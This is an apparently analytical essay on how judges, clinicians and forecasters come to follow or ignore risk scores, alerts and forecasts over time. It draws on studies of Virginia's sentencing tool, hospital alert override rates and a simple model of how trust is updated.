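In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the state also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and a new Sentencing Commission had to find the ones least likely to reoffend. The commission piloted a risk tool in six judicial circuits from 1998 and launched a revised version statewide on 1 July 2002.

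The tool covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies who have no violent convictions and for whom the ordinary sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. It adds up points for age, sex and criminal record, and until 2013 it also counted employment and marital status. Anyone who scores below the cutoff gets a recommendation for diversion, which means no custody for people facing jail but can be a short jail term for people facing prison (more than 12 months).

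Only about 12% of felony convictions in Virginia follow a trial. The rest follow guilty pleas, and prosecutors and defence lawyers often agree on a sentence that the judge only has to approve. When Stevenson and Doleac write about judges using the score, they include prosecutors who had it while negotiating.

### The jump at the cutoff, year by year

Using data from fiscal years 2003 and 2004, the first two years of statewide use, Stevenson and Doleac found a jump at the cutoff of 6 percentage points in incarceration and about 23% in sentence length. Sentence length is probably the better outcome to follow, because moving someone from prison to a short jail term doesn't change whether they are incarcerated.

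Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in the *Online Appendix* to the later journal version, also report the jump in months. Among 9,404 people with scores, those just above the cutoff received sentences about 1.75 months longer than those just below it, against an average sentence of 10.7 months. The estimated proportional increase is 0.235, or roughly 23%, with a standard error of 0.111, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 45%.

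Stevenson and Doleac repeated the estimate on rolling two-year samples, starting with fiscal years 2003–04 and then 2004–05, to see whether this influence lasted. The jump in sentence length was largest in the first window and smaller in the second. In most of the later windows, the 95% confidence interval included zero. The pattern was similar when they used a narrower or wider range of scores around the cutoff, and when they measured incarceration instead of sentence length.

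The first two windows both contain fiscal year 2004, so the drop between them comes entirely from replacing 2003 with 2005 and, if real, happened quickly.

But a confidence interval that includes zero doesn't show that the effect is zero. If the estimate for every window were as imprecise as the appendix's estimate for the first, the standard error of the difference between two separate windows would be √2 × 0.111, or about 0.157. The jump would then have to fall by about 0.31 for the change to be statistically significant at the usual level. The jump was only 0.235 initially, so the tool's influence could have disappeared completely without a comparison of two windows showing a significant change.

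The later windows together are more persuasive. If the true jump had stayed at 0.235, with the same standard error, a little over half of the later intervals should have excluded zero, but most included it. Neighbouring windows share a year of cases, so there are fewer independent tests than windows, but the results still make a decline more likely than not.

The result has become less prominent since 2019, when the paper's abstract reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The abstract of the 2024 version by Stevenson and Doleac, in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, omits this finding. The appendix's robustness tables include many tests of the effects around the time of adoption but don't repeat the rolling-window analysis. Authors often cut secondary findings from abstracts, so the omission is not a retraction. Still, the rolling-window estimates come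 from a discussion paper in a series intended for preliminary work. The first-window estimate has also become less certain, since the 2019 paper reported the jump in sentence length as significant at the 1% level, while the appendix's figures imply a p-value of about 3%.

### Fewer diversions for low scorers

The second measure in the 2019 paper is the share of low-risk defendants who received a diversion. Stevenson and Doleac plot it from 1998 to 2017 and describe a gentle decline, from 45–50% in the earlier years to 35–40% in the later ones. This is an adherence rate, so any of the factors that affect such rates could have contributed to the decline.

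Until mid-2002, the series can cover only the pilot, which used a different version of the tool in six circuits. In the first two statewide years, the rate outside those circuits was 44%. Measured from that rate, the decline is between 4 and 9 points, smaller than the full series suggests.

A separate count of the Sentencing Commission's records makes it look smaller still. In fiscal year 2016, 42% of low scorers received an alternative sentence. The two counts may define an alternative sentence differently, and they don't cover exactly the same courts. The 2016 count also gives the rate for people above the cutoff, who had no recommendation for diversion:

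| Share receiving diversion | Fiscal years 2003–04 | Fiscal year 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the cutoff (diversion recommended) | 44% | 42% |
| Above the cutoff (no recommendation) | 16% | 23% |
| Gap | 28 points | 19 points |

If the figures are comparable, judges barely changed how they treated low scorers but became more lenient with everyone else, so the gap between the two groups narrowed. That would fit the shrinking jump at the cutoff. An agency that tracked only whether judges followed recommendations to divert would have missed most of this change. However, the tool had changed by 2016, and some of the narrowing may only reflect differences in how it sorted defendants.

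### Attention, usefulness and other explanations

Stevenson and Doleac suggest two reasons for the decline. Judges may have paid more attention to the tool when it was new and training sessions reminded them of it, or they may have tried it and found that it didn't help. The paper's introduction and conclusion mention only the second reason, but the data don't support it any more strongly than the first.

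The speed of the drop is evidence against one version of the second explanation, in which judges saw the tool's predictions fail. The tool predicts whether someone will have a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. By the end of the second window, in June 2005, hardly anyone sentenced under the statewide tool had been free for that long, so judges could not yet have known how accurate it was.

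Judges could have decided much sooner that they disagreed with the score. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier adult incarcerations add only nine. But judges tended to treat youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac found that among defendants with the same score and guideline sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive a diversion. A judge with that view of youth would need only a few months of cases to conclude that the score penalised the wrong people.

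Longer experience with the tool probably wouldn't have persuaded such a judge. Given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, the tool assigns the higher score to the reoffender about 58% of the time, according to Stevenson and Doleac, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A more complex machine-learning model that they built from the same records and additional data reached only 59%, so the tool is weak mostly because the records contain little information about future crime.

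Fifteen years after the tool's launch, 85 of Virginia's 161 Circuit Court judges replied to a survey about it, conducted between November 2017 and January 2018. About eight in ten respondents described themselves as familiar or very familiar with the tool, but only half always or almost always considered its result, and 38% relied primarily on their own experience. Stevenson and Doleac quote one judge who wrote, "I also don't go to psychics."

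These answers make it unlikely that most judges had forgotten about the tool. Many knew it well and gave it little weight. But the survey took place only once, so it can't show whether the same judges had relied on the tool more in 2003. The judges who didn't reply may also have cared less about the tool than those who did.

The survey suggests a third possible cause, a shortage of alternatives to jail. Seven in ten judges rated local options, such as outpatient drug or mental health programmes, as less than adequate, and three quarters said that having more options would change their sentencing. One judge described a 13-week wait for a first mental health interview. Judges can't easily follow a recommendation to divert people when programmes have no places, so the jump at the cutoff would shrink if places became scarcer.

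A shortage of programmes could explain the timing only if supply fell relative to need between 2003 and 2005, and the survey has no evidence on that. A shortage also doesn't fully explain why diversion was so rare. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) note that rates were low even in many of the state's most populous counties, which presumably had more programmes. The strictest judges diverted about 20% of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and the most lenient diverted almost 70%.

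Changes to the tool are harder to dismiss as an explanation. The cutoff rose in July 2004, on the first day of fiscal year 2005, so the first window with a smaller jump is also the first to include the higher cutoff. The change affected few defendants, but they were near the cutoff, and the estimate depends mainly on defendants there. The 2013 revision, which removed employment and marital status, came too late to explain the early drop, and Stevenson and Doleac found no change in incarceration rates or sentence lengths when it took effect.

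The set of cases with a completed form may also have changed. In the early records, about 30% of apparently eligible offenders had no form, partly because plea deals had already fixed their sentences. In the 2016 count, about 12% of forms were missing. If staff had begun scoring more of these plea-deal cases, where the score could hardly affect the sentence, the tool's average influence would have fallen even if no judge had changed how they used it. This is only a possibility, because the two counts define eligibility differently.

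One change in judges' incentives should have strengthened the score's influence by widening the jump in diversion rates at the cutoff. Since 2009, the legislature has formally considered compliance with the sentencing guidelines when deciding whether to reappoint a judge. Diverting someone counts as compliance if they scored low, but usually not if they scored high. This gave judges who worried about reappointment a new reason to reserve diversion for people below the cutoff.

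The best explanation for such a fast drop seems to be that judges stopped paying the score the attention they gave it at first, and perhaps also that they soon disagreed with how it treated age. The new cutoff and statistical noise remain serious alternatives. Following individual judges from 2002 onwards would help to separate these causes, since the statewide estimates can't show whether the judges who had used the score most were the ones who stopped.

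### Pennsylvania, where influence never rose

Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool in July 2020, and its judges largely ignored it from the start. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Dasha Pruss interviewed 15 criminal judges in five counties. Only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected a decision. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk probably knew more about risk tools than their colleagues, so use among other judges may have been even lower. The state's Sentencing Commission also found no change in the decisions it had designed the tool to influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly describe the effect of such tools on bail and sentencing decisions as modest or nonexistent.

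The tool calculates a score from 0 to 18, but judges don't see it. For people with low or high scores, the words "Additional Information" appear in a small box on the sentencing form to prompt judges to order a background report before deciding. The commission had planned to show judges much more, but it removed the most controversial parts after receiving over 100 mostly hostile public testimonies.

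The remaining prompt concerned whether to order a report, and judges had already settled that for themselves. Some ordered one in every trial case and others almost never did. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, and a report could take 60 days or longer, which might mean two more months in jail for a low-risk defendant. Several judges didn't know where to look on the form, partly because the pandemic had disrupted the commission's training campaign. Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms explains little of this. Four of the judges were vocal supporters of other risk tools, but only one of the four regularly consulted this tool.

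A raw adherence rate would overstate the tool's small influence, because a judge who orders a report in every trial case counts as following every prompt in those cases, even if the judge reads none of them.

Virginia's tool had three advantages at its launch. It recommended a type of sentence instead of more paperwork, judges could impose that sentence without a written justification, and training reminded them to use the tool, whereas Pennsylvania's campaign stalled. Pennsylvania saw no early rise, as one would expect if launch attention caused Virginia's early jump, but the two tools recommended such different things that the comparison can't show whether it did.

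## Why clinicians dismiss repeated alerts

The court studies couldn't follow individual judges through their first hundred risk scores, so they can't show whether repetition alone weakens a person's response to a recommendation. Hospitals have better records because their software logs each warning with the time, the patient and the clinician who saw it. Some logs cover a decade, and override rates often rise over the years. Habituation probably accounts for part of the rise, but there is stronger evidence that clinicians get too many alerts and that most are wrong.

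### How an alert fires and what counts as an override

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record, including allergies, other medicines and age, and displays an alert if one of its rules matches. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, where an allergy alert halts the order until the doctor either accepts the alert or overrides it and picks a reason from a list. The alert is in effect a recommendation not to give the drug, but it is based on a fixed rule rather than an estimate of risk.

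Allergy alerts also fire for many drugs that aren't on the patient's allergy list. An order for codeine triggers an alert if the list contains morphine, because the two belong to the same class. Some alerts fire for drugs in different classes that might cause a similar reaction. Of the 101,492 allergy alerts at the Birmingham hospital in 2023, only 9.7% concerned the exact drug on the list.

Other alerts are reminders, which typically appear when a clinician opens a patient's record and suggest an action, such as giving a flu vaccine.

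Researchers count overrides in different ways. In Birmingham, the doctor has to click a button to override an alert. Other systems let the doctor ignore the message, so researchers check whether the doctor then canceled the drug or changed the dose. A study of reminders may count only a click on "accept" as acceptance, so a doctor who closes a vaccine reminder and orders the vaccine from another screen is counted as having overridden it. Published override rates for drug safety alerts range from 49% to 96%, according to *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a paper on using overrides to train medical AI. Some of that variation must come from differences in how studies define an override.

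### Habituation and overload

The usual explanation for high override rates is "alert fatigue", but the term has two meanings. One is habituation to one type of alert, which is essentially the definition quoted in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review of 69 articles (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018). The other is overload, in which clinicians receive more alerts than they have time or attention to sort through, especially if many are uninformative.

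The two can occur together, but they lead to different predictions:

| Event | If habituation dominates | If overload dominates |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital launches a new alert | The response starts high, then falls | The response is low from the start if clinicians already get many alerts |
| The hospital withdraws other alerts | The response to the remaining alert changes little | The response to the remaining alert improves |
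| The hospital changes how an alert looks | The response recovers for a while | The response changes little |
| A new doctor arrives | The newcomer responds more than colleagues do | The newcomer soon responds about as much as colleagues do |

A hospital that blames habituation might redesign its alerts every year, while one that blames overload would do better to delete some of them.

When a hospital withdraws alerts, its override rate can fall even if clinicians treat the remaining alerts as they did before. In one children's hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital withdrew irrelevant alerts. Relief from overload could explain the drop, but so could the removal of alerts that pharmacists nearly always overrode. Suppose pharmacists override 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital withdraws 50 that they always overrode. If they treat the other 50 as before,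 they override 43 of them, which is 86%.

### A direct test in New York clinics

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on the same clinicians. It used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 primary care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of clinics in and around New York City. These clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders and 326,203 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders and almost no drug alerts.

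To test for overload, the researchers compared each clinician's acceptance rate with the amount and complexity of the clinician's work. They measured amount by the number of patients and visits per year, and complexity by the number of alerts per visit and the patients' other illnesses. They could not review more than a million alerts by hand to see which were informative, so they used repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts. They counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

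Clinicians with more patients or more visits accepted reminders about as often as their colleagues did, although these annual totals don't show whether a clinician was rushed when a reminder appeared. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The pattern was similar but weaker for drug alerts, partly because clinicians accepted so few of them that the rate could hardly fall.

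A 30% lower acceptance rate is close to what we would see if clinicians had time to act on only a limited number of reminders. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.6 per visit. At four reminders, the estimate implies an acceptance rate of 14%, or 0.56 per visit, so the clinician acts on nearly the same number and dismisses the rest. The limited-capacity model of a judge's response to "high risk" flags works the same way.

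The finding on repeats is harder to interpret, because overriding an alert can cause the repeat. A reminder should not return once the clinician gives the vaccine, but it may reappear at the next visit if the clinician doesn't. Clinicians who override more would then see more repeats, even if repetition had no effect on them. Clinicians who overrode the first reminder for a patient overrode 87.9% of the later ones, compared with 51.9% for those who accepted the first. That could be habit, but it could also be that the same patient refused the vaccine each time.

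To test for habituation, Ancker and colleagues looked for reminders that had launched during the study, had run for at least six months and had reached enough clinicians. Only six qualified, with monthly data for 46 clinicians. If habituation were strong, acceptance should have peaked soon after launch and then dropped. Only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, followed that pattern, probably because patients who came in later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined. Acceptance of the remaining three showed no clear trend.

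This is the most direct evidence against habituation, but it covers only six reminders, none of them a drug alert. The clinicians were already receiving a median of more than 4,000 reminders a year. If they had become habituated to reminders in general, they might have dismissed a new one from its first day because it looked like all the others. Légat and colleagues note that fatigue from one type of alert may reduce the response to other types. A study of new alerts could not distinguish this broader habituation from overload, so the New York data mainly rule out the narrower kind, in which the response to each alert declines separately.

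### Evidence that exposure reduces the response

*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) found a steady decline in doctors' responses to alerts that a patient might qualify for a clinical trial. The study randomly assigned 178 doctors to receive the alerts and followed them for 36 weeks. Their response rate fell by 2.7% per time period and was still between 30% and 40% at the end.

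Ancker and colleagues report that doctors' responsiveness to alerts fell by about 2.7% per week, from roughly 50% to 35%. Those figures are inconsistent, since a 2.7% weekly decline from 50% would reach about 19% after 36 weeks. The 2.7% drop probably occurred every two or three weeks instead. In either case, doctors kept most of their initial responsiveness for the better part of a year.

Random assignment determined who received the alerts, but it doesn't show why the decline occurred among recipients, because other things were also changing over those 36 weeks. For example, doctors may have already considered most of their eligible patients. According to an excerpt from the paper in the trade publication Health Data Management, referrals to the trial fell faster than responses did, which would be expected if fewer suitable patients remained. To isolate habituation, researchers would have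 to start the alerts at different times for different doctors, then compare experienced recipients with new ones in the same week.

The most detailed person-by-person evidence comes from a hospital campus in Singapore. In March 2017 it introduced an alert that appeared whenever a doctor opened the record of a patient who had had a urinary catheter for a long time and was at risk of infection. The doctor could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert, in which case it came back the next time. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) analysed 66,049 of these alerts, shown to 1,152 doctors over roughly the first 20 months. The doctors dismissed 91.2% of them.

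On average, doctors took 5.90 seconds to deal with their first alert and 2.43 seconds to deal with their 60th. They dismissed nearly three quarters of all alerts in under three seconds, and 13% in under one second, which is hardly long enough to read the message. Interns and senior specialists were about equally quick.

Wang and colleagues tested for habit with a score that starts at zero and changes after every alert:

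new habit strength = old habit strength + α × (action − old habit strength)

The action is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast habits form. With α at 0.1, a doctor's habit strength is 0.65 after dismissing 10 alerts in a row and 0.88 after 20. Acting on the next alert lowers it only to 0.79, so a single considered response weakens an established habit only slightly.

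One study compared each doctor with themselves at different times and found that an increase of one standard deviation in habit strength raised the odds of dismissal by 64% to 81%. A doctor who already dismisses 91% of alerts would then dismiss about 94% or 95%.

Habit is a plausible explanation for this pattern, but the habit score is a weighted average of past dismissals, which can predict the next one for other reasons. The average patient set off 35 alerts, often with several doctors involved. A consultant who opened the record to check a blood test might reasonably leave the catheter to the doctor in charge every time. Faster handling doesn't necessarily indicate habit either, since nobody needs to reread a message they have seen 59 times. Doctors received only 57 alerts on average, so the timing for the 60th alert leaves out many of the doctors included in the timing for the first.

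### Override rates over several years

The longest series, reported by Topaz, Seger and colleagues in *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, covers 611,192 common allergy alerts for inpatients at two large teaching hospitals in Boston. The override rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, so the share of alerts that doctors accepted fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%.

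Earlier studies at one of the two hospitals had found override rates of about 50% in 1995 and 80% in 2002. If those figures are comparable, most of the increase came before the decade that Topaz and colleagues studied. They suggest that alert fatigue explains the trend. They report only small additions to the alert rules over the decade and no major systematic change, which makes a redesign of the tool an unlikely cause. But their data pool all the alerts in each year, so they can't show whether any individual doctor became less responsive to alerts.

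A change in the mix of alerts may instead explain the rise in the override rate. Doctors overrode 77.4% of first-time alerts and 89.7% of repeats, so a growing share of repeats would raise the overall rate. But that share would have had to grow by about 35 percentage points to explain the whole rise. Alerts for opioid painkillers also became more common, but doctors overrode these only five or six points more often than other alerts. Even a ten-point increase in their share would therefore explain less than one point of the rise.

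The Boston doctors still noticed what the alerts were about. When a patient's list contained Percocet, a painkiller that combines oxycodone and acetaminophen, they overrode about 95% of the alerts for hydromorphone, a related drug, but only 37% of the alerts for the same oxycodone and acetaminophen combination. If they had dismissed every alert by reflex, the two rates would have been similar.

A rising override rate can mislead, because alerts may be stopping or changing more orders even as doctors override a larger share of them. Légat and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues found this pattern in allergy alerts at a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital system in Puget Sound. Doctors there overrode 72 of 105 allergy alerts (69%) in 2001 and 341 of 420 (81%) in 2006, while the override rate for critical drug-interaction alerts barely changed, from 88% to 87%. Allergy alerts also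 became more than four times as common, rising from 0.25% of orders to 1.13%. As a result, the number of allergy alerts doctors accepted rose from about 8 per 10,000 orders (33 in about 42,600) to about 21 (79 in about 37,000).

*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) studied a hospital in Seoul whose new system shows a coloured message under the order instead of a pop-up. It included only the 993 doctors who had written orders in every month from July 2016 to December 2017, which removes most of the effect of staff turnover. They overrode 61.9% of 2.7 million alerts. The override rate began to rise at about month 12, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

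Habituation would normally reduce adherence most steeply early on, so it doesn't fit well with a change after a year. The number of alerts also increased after the first year, which points towards overload. Doctors who received more alerts had larger increases in overrides, but this fits either explanation, because more alerts mean both more exposure and a heavier load. Cha and colleagues know of no major change to the system at that point, but they can't rule out an effect from changes to its rules.

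Override rates don't always rise. Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, followed an alert at Sanford Health, an American hospital group, for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 232 | 413 | 513 | 591 | 612 |
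| Override rate | 40% | 36% | 34% | 38% | 40% |

The alert removes the painkiller by default and offers a suitable alternative. It is also rare, with about 600 alerts a year at most across the whole group, so few doctors can have seen it often enough to grow tired of it. Its record shows that an override rate can hold steady for more than four years when an alert is specific and infrequent, but not that doctors are immune to habituation.

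### When dismissing an alert is the right decision

At the Birmingham hospital, doctors overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts in 2023. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy went on their record. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital could potentially suppress 50% to 70% of the alerts safely. Similarly, the most common reason doctors in Boston gave for an override was that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

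Several research teams have had pharmacists or doctors check overrides against the patient's chart to judge whether they were appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides. In one of them, outpatient doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts at nearly the same rate (77% and 78%), but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides.

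The sensible override rate depends on precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose that a clinician acts on 90% of correct alerts and dismisses 95% of false ones:

| Per 1,000 alerts | Precision 12% | Precision 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 120 | 400 |
| False alerts | 880 | 600 |
| Correct alerts overridden | 12 | 40 |
| False alerts overridden | 836 | 570 |
| Override rate | 84.8% | 61.0% |

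The same clinician, with the same skill, overrides the less precise tool's alerts at a rate 24 percentage points higher. If a tool's precision falls over the years, overrides should therefore rise even if clinicians pay just as much attention. But a clinician who dismissed 84.8% of the less precise tool's alerts at random would have the same override rate and miss about 102 of the 120 correct alerts instead of 12.

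Some clinicians can't tell correct alerts from false ones without further checks. For them, acting on an alert makes sense if

precision × benefit of acting on a correct alert > (1 − precision) × cost of acting on a false one

At 12% precision, the benefit of acting on a true alert has to be more than 7.3 times the harm of acting on a false one. An extra blood test for a patient who might have a deadly infection could easily meet that threshold, while withholding a painkiller that the patient has taken safely before probably would not. The harm also rises with the number of alerts, because each false one takes time from other patients. It is therefore hard in practice to tell whether clinicians dismiss alerts because they are overloaded or because dismissing them is reasonable.

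### Machine-learning alerts

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* gives a precision of 12% for the Epic Sepsis Model, meaning that 12% of its flags were correct. The model is a widely used tool that looks for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The outside evaluation covered 38,455 hospital stays and found that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and correctly left 83% of other patients unflagged, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. Together, these figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. Most flags are false because most patients don't have sepsis. In those 1,000 stays, the model would flag 22 of the 66 patients with sepsis and 159 of the 934 without it.

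The precision clinicians experience may differ from the published figure. *P-WIN deployment*, a paper on a tool for children's intensive care, points out that evaluations often count patients, whereas staff respond to individual alerts. A patient without sepsis who sets off ten alerts counts as one false positive in an evaluation that counts patients, but staff have to respond to ten false alarms.

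There is little evidence on how clinicians' responses to risk tools change over the years. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Without figures for earlier years, nobody can tell whether the rate had fallen to that level or had been that low from the start. *Learning from Disagreement* describes research on overrides as overwhelmingly about one-off encounters, although clinicians who manage chronic illness may get recommendations about the same patients for months.

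Early testing of a newer tool suggests that clinicians can quickly lose patience with alerts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, which uses a language model to check clinicians' work at the clinic operator Penda. In testing, it raised red alerts over missing details in patients' histories, and acknowledging one alert could set off another. The developers noticed the excessive alerts immediately. They found that clinicians might start to ignore them, and changed the triggers before launch. Because the problem appeared during testing, it looks more like overload or false alarms than slow habituation.

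Clinicians have responded much better to TREWS, a sepsis tool from Johns Hopkins. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that it produced 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of them, and 38% of the evaluated alerts ended in confirmed sepsis. This shows that staff can keep engaging with a machine-learning alert well after its launch, but there could still have been a decline within the two years. Yearly figures would also be hard to interpret because TREWS learns from clinicians' behaviour, so a change between the first year and the second could come from the staff, the tool, or the tool's adjustment to the staff.

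## How experience with a tool raises or lowers trust in it

Trust, in this sense, is a person's estimate of the chance that a tool's next recommendation will be correct. A clinician who dismisses an alert because the last twenty were false has learned something about how often the tool is right. This learning is distinct from habituation, which needs only repetition. Trust can rise or fall with experience, which helps explain why some people rely on a tool more after months of use and others rely on it less. The direction depends on how good the tool is and on which of its mistakes people see.

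### A simple model of trust

A simple model changes a person's trust after every case in which they find out whether the tool was right:

after a success: new trust = old trust + s × (1 − old trust)

after a failure: new trust = old trust − f × old trust

Trust ranges from 0 to 1. The learning rate s is the share of the remaining doubt that one success removes, and f is the share of the existing trust that one failure removes. The formula resembles the one for the habit score in the Singapore catheter study, but that score depended on what the doctor had done, while trust depends on whether the tool was right.

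People also have to trust the tool more than they trust themselves before they will defer to it. Suppose everyone in an office sees the same cases, starts with a trust of 0.60, and learns at the rates s = 0.05 and f = 0.40. Their confidence in their own judgement is spread evenly from 0.40 to 0.90, and each person defers to the tool when their trust in it is higher than that. The tool is right 20 times in a row, makes one conspicuous mistake, and is then right again:

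| Point in the sequence | Trust | Share of staff who defer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 40% |
| After 20 successes | 0.86 | 91% |
| After one failure | 0.51 | 23% |
| After 10 more successes | 0.71 | 62% |
| After 24 more successes | 0.86 | 92% |

One mistake lowers trust by more than the 20 successes had raised it, and it takes 24 further successes to restore what was lost. The adherence rate would vary less than the figures in the last column, because staff who rely on their own judgement often agree with the tool anyway.

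The trend in adherence would depend on which cases were recorded, even though the same people learned in the same way throughout. Records of the first 20 cases would show a rise. Records that began at the 20th case and stopped soon after the mistake would show a fall, and records from the 20th case to the 45th would show a U shape.

Over many cases, trust settles around the level where average gains and losses balance. If the tool is right in a share p of cases, that level is

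long-run trust = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If s and f are equal, long-run trust equals p, so people estimate the tool's accuracy correctly. With the rates above, long-run trust is only 0.70 for a tool that is right 95% of the time and 0.53 for one that is right 90% of the time. Trust in the better tool will rise among people who start at 0.50 and fall among those who start at 0.90. Overselling a tool in training could therefore cause adherence to decline later, even if the tool works exactly as designed.

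### Laboratory evidence on trust after an error

The learning rates in the example are invented, but experiments support the general pattern. In classic experiments from the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had volunteers run a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they could control the pumps by hand or leave them to the automatic system. Trust fell when a fault appeared and then recovered gradually. The volunteers tended to use the automatic controls when they trusted them more than they trusted their own manual control, which is the comparison in the model.

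In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to stake money on it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. People who had seen no forecasts presumably imagined a better model than the real one. *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2021) reviews several related experiments. In one, people gave more weight to bad news about an adviser than to good news, which supports the idea that failures lower trust more than successes raise it. In another, people relied more on a decision aid when nobody had told them how accurate it was. Other researchers attribute such results to an expectation that algorithms, unlike people, should be perfect.

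These findings are consistent with trust that starts too high and then falls. But an hour-long experiment can't show whether trust recovers over the following months, and its participants usually learn the outcome of every prediction, which staff in courts and agencies rarely do.

### Errors that people never see

Judges see how released defendants behave but never how detained ones would have behaved, so only the tool's lenient mistakes reduce their trust. Over time, we expect judges to become more wary of recommendations to release than of recommendations to detain, even if the tool makes both kinds of mistake equally often.

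Detention also prevents trust from recovering. In the worked example, the staff regain their trust because they see the tool succeed ten more times, even though most of them are overriding it. A judge who jails the next ten people the tool would have released sees none of those successes, so the judge's trust stays at 0.51. Kentucky's decline is consistent with this, since failures to appear rose after the reform, but nobody measured the judges' trust in the tool. Slow feedback also weakens learning, as with Virginia's predictions of reconviction within three years.

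People whose job is to check a tool find its errors only if they look for them. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases, checking catches half of the errors, and each undetected error adds an hour of work. Each check then saves 0.10 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes on average. If a check takes two and a half minutes, the reviewer should check every case.

The reviewer doesn't know the true error rate, however, and has to rely on trust. The table uses the same learning rates as before and assumes that an error the reviewer misses looks like a success:

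| | Reviewer checks every case | Reviewer checks one case in five |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors the reviewer sees | 50% | 10% |
| Long-run trust | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| What a check seems to be worth | 9 minutes | 2.2 minutes |

A reviewer who checks the tool's results diligently keeps finding errors, and so has good reason to keep checking. A reviewer who checks only occasionally finds so few errors that a check no longer seems worth the two and a half minutes it takes. This reviewer may stop checking, and then will find no errors. Both respond sensibly to what they have seen of the same tool. A busy month in which a careful reviewer has to skip most checks could be enough to turn them permanently into an occasional one.

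### Planners who kept overriding for years

Companies that forecast sales get better feedback than courts do, because they see the sales figures whether or not anyone accepted the forecast. Their staff may still not learn from those figures. Fildes and Goodwin studied the British subsidiary of an American pharmaceutical company, which bought software in about 1997 to predict demand for its medicines and used it until 2015. The software produced forecasts rather than risk scores, but managers could override them in much the same way.

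A logistics manager first generated a baseline forecast for each product. Managers often replaced the software's automatic forecast, either by choosing how many months of past sales it used or by dragging the trend line with a mouse until it looked right. Product and marketing managers then met to adjust the result for events the software couldn't account for, such as a large tender. The meetings alone took about 80 hours of managers' time a month.

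Fildes and Goodwin examined 3,264 forecasts from 2003 and 2004. The managers' baselines and those a similar program produced automatically were almost equally accurate, with median errors of 14.5% and 14.8%. Managers then changed 62% of the baselines in the meetings. These changes reduced error slightly overall but improved only about half of the forecasts. Downward adjustments cut the average error by about 20%, while upward ones raised it by about 11%, probably because managers were too optimistic about good news.

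The managers could have discovered this pattern themselves if they had kept a record of the original automatic forecasts. Without one, they saw how far the final forecast was from actual sales but not whether their own changes had helped. They also tended to look for a cause behind every rise or fall in sales, even those that were probably random, so each unexplained change looked like a failure of the software.

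Some of the software's failures were real and easy to spot, because managers knew about a coming event that its forecast didn't account for. Fildes and Goodwin argue that these cases also damaged managers' confidence in its forecasts for ordinary months. In terms of the model, managers were updating a single estimate of trust when they needed two, one for months with special events and one for months without.

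One manager called the system "the best available", and the managers referred to the final figures as "System forecasts" even after altering them. If a survey had asked whether they trusted the software, they would probably have said yes. Fildes and Goodwin therefore distinguish between accepting a system and accepting its output. Managers valued this system partly because it was easy to override, and because overriding it let them show their knowledge of the market.

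The study spans fifteen years but didn't follow the same people throughout. The figures on adjustments cover only 2003 and 2004, and Fildes and Goodwin learned about later years by interviewing new contacts after the company had changed its process. The case shows that an organisation can keep overriding a tool for years without checking whether this helps, but not how any individual planner's trust changed.

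### Drivers in their first month with partial automation

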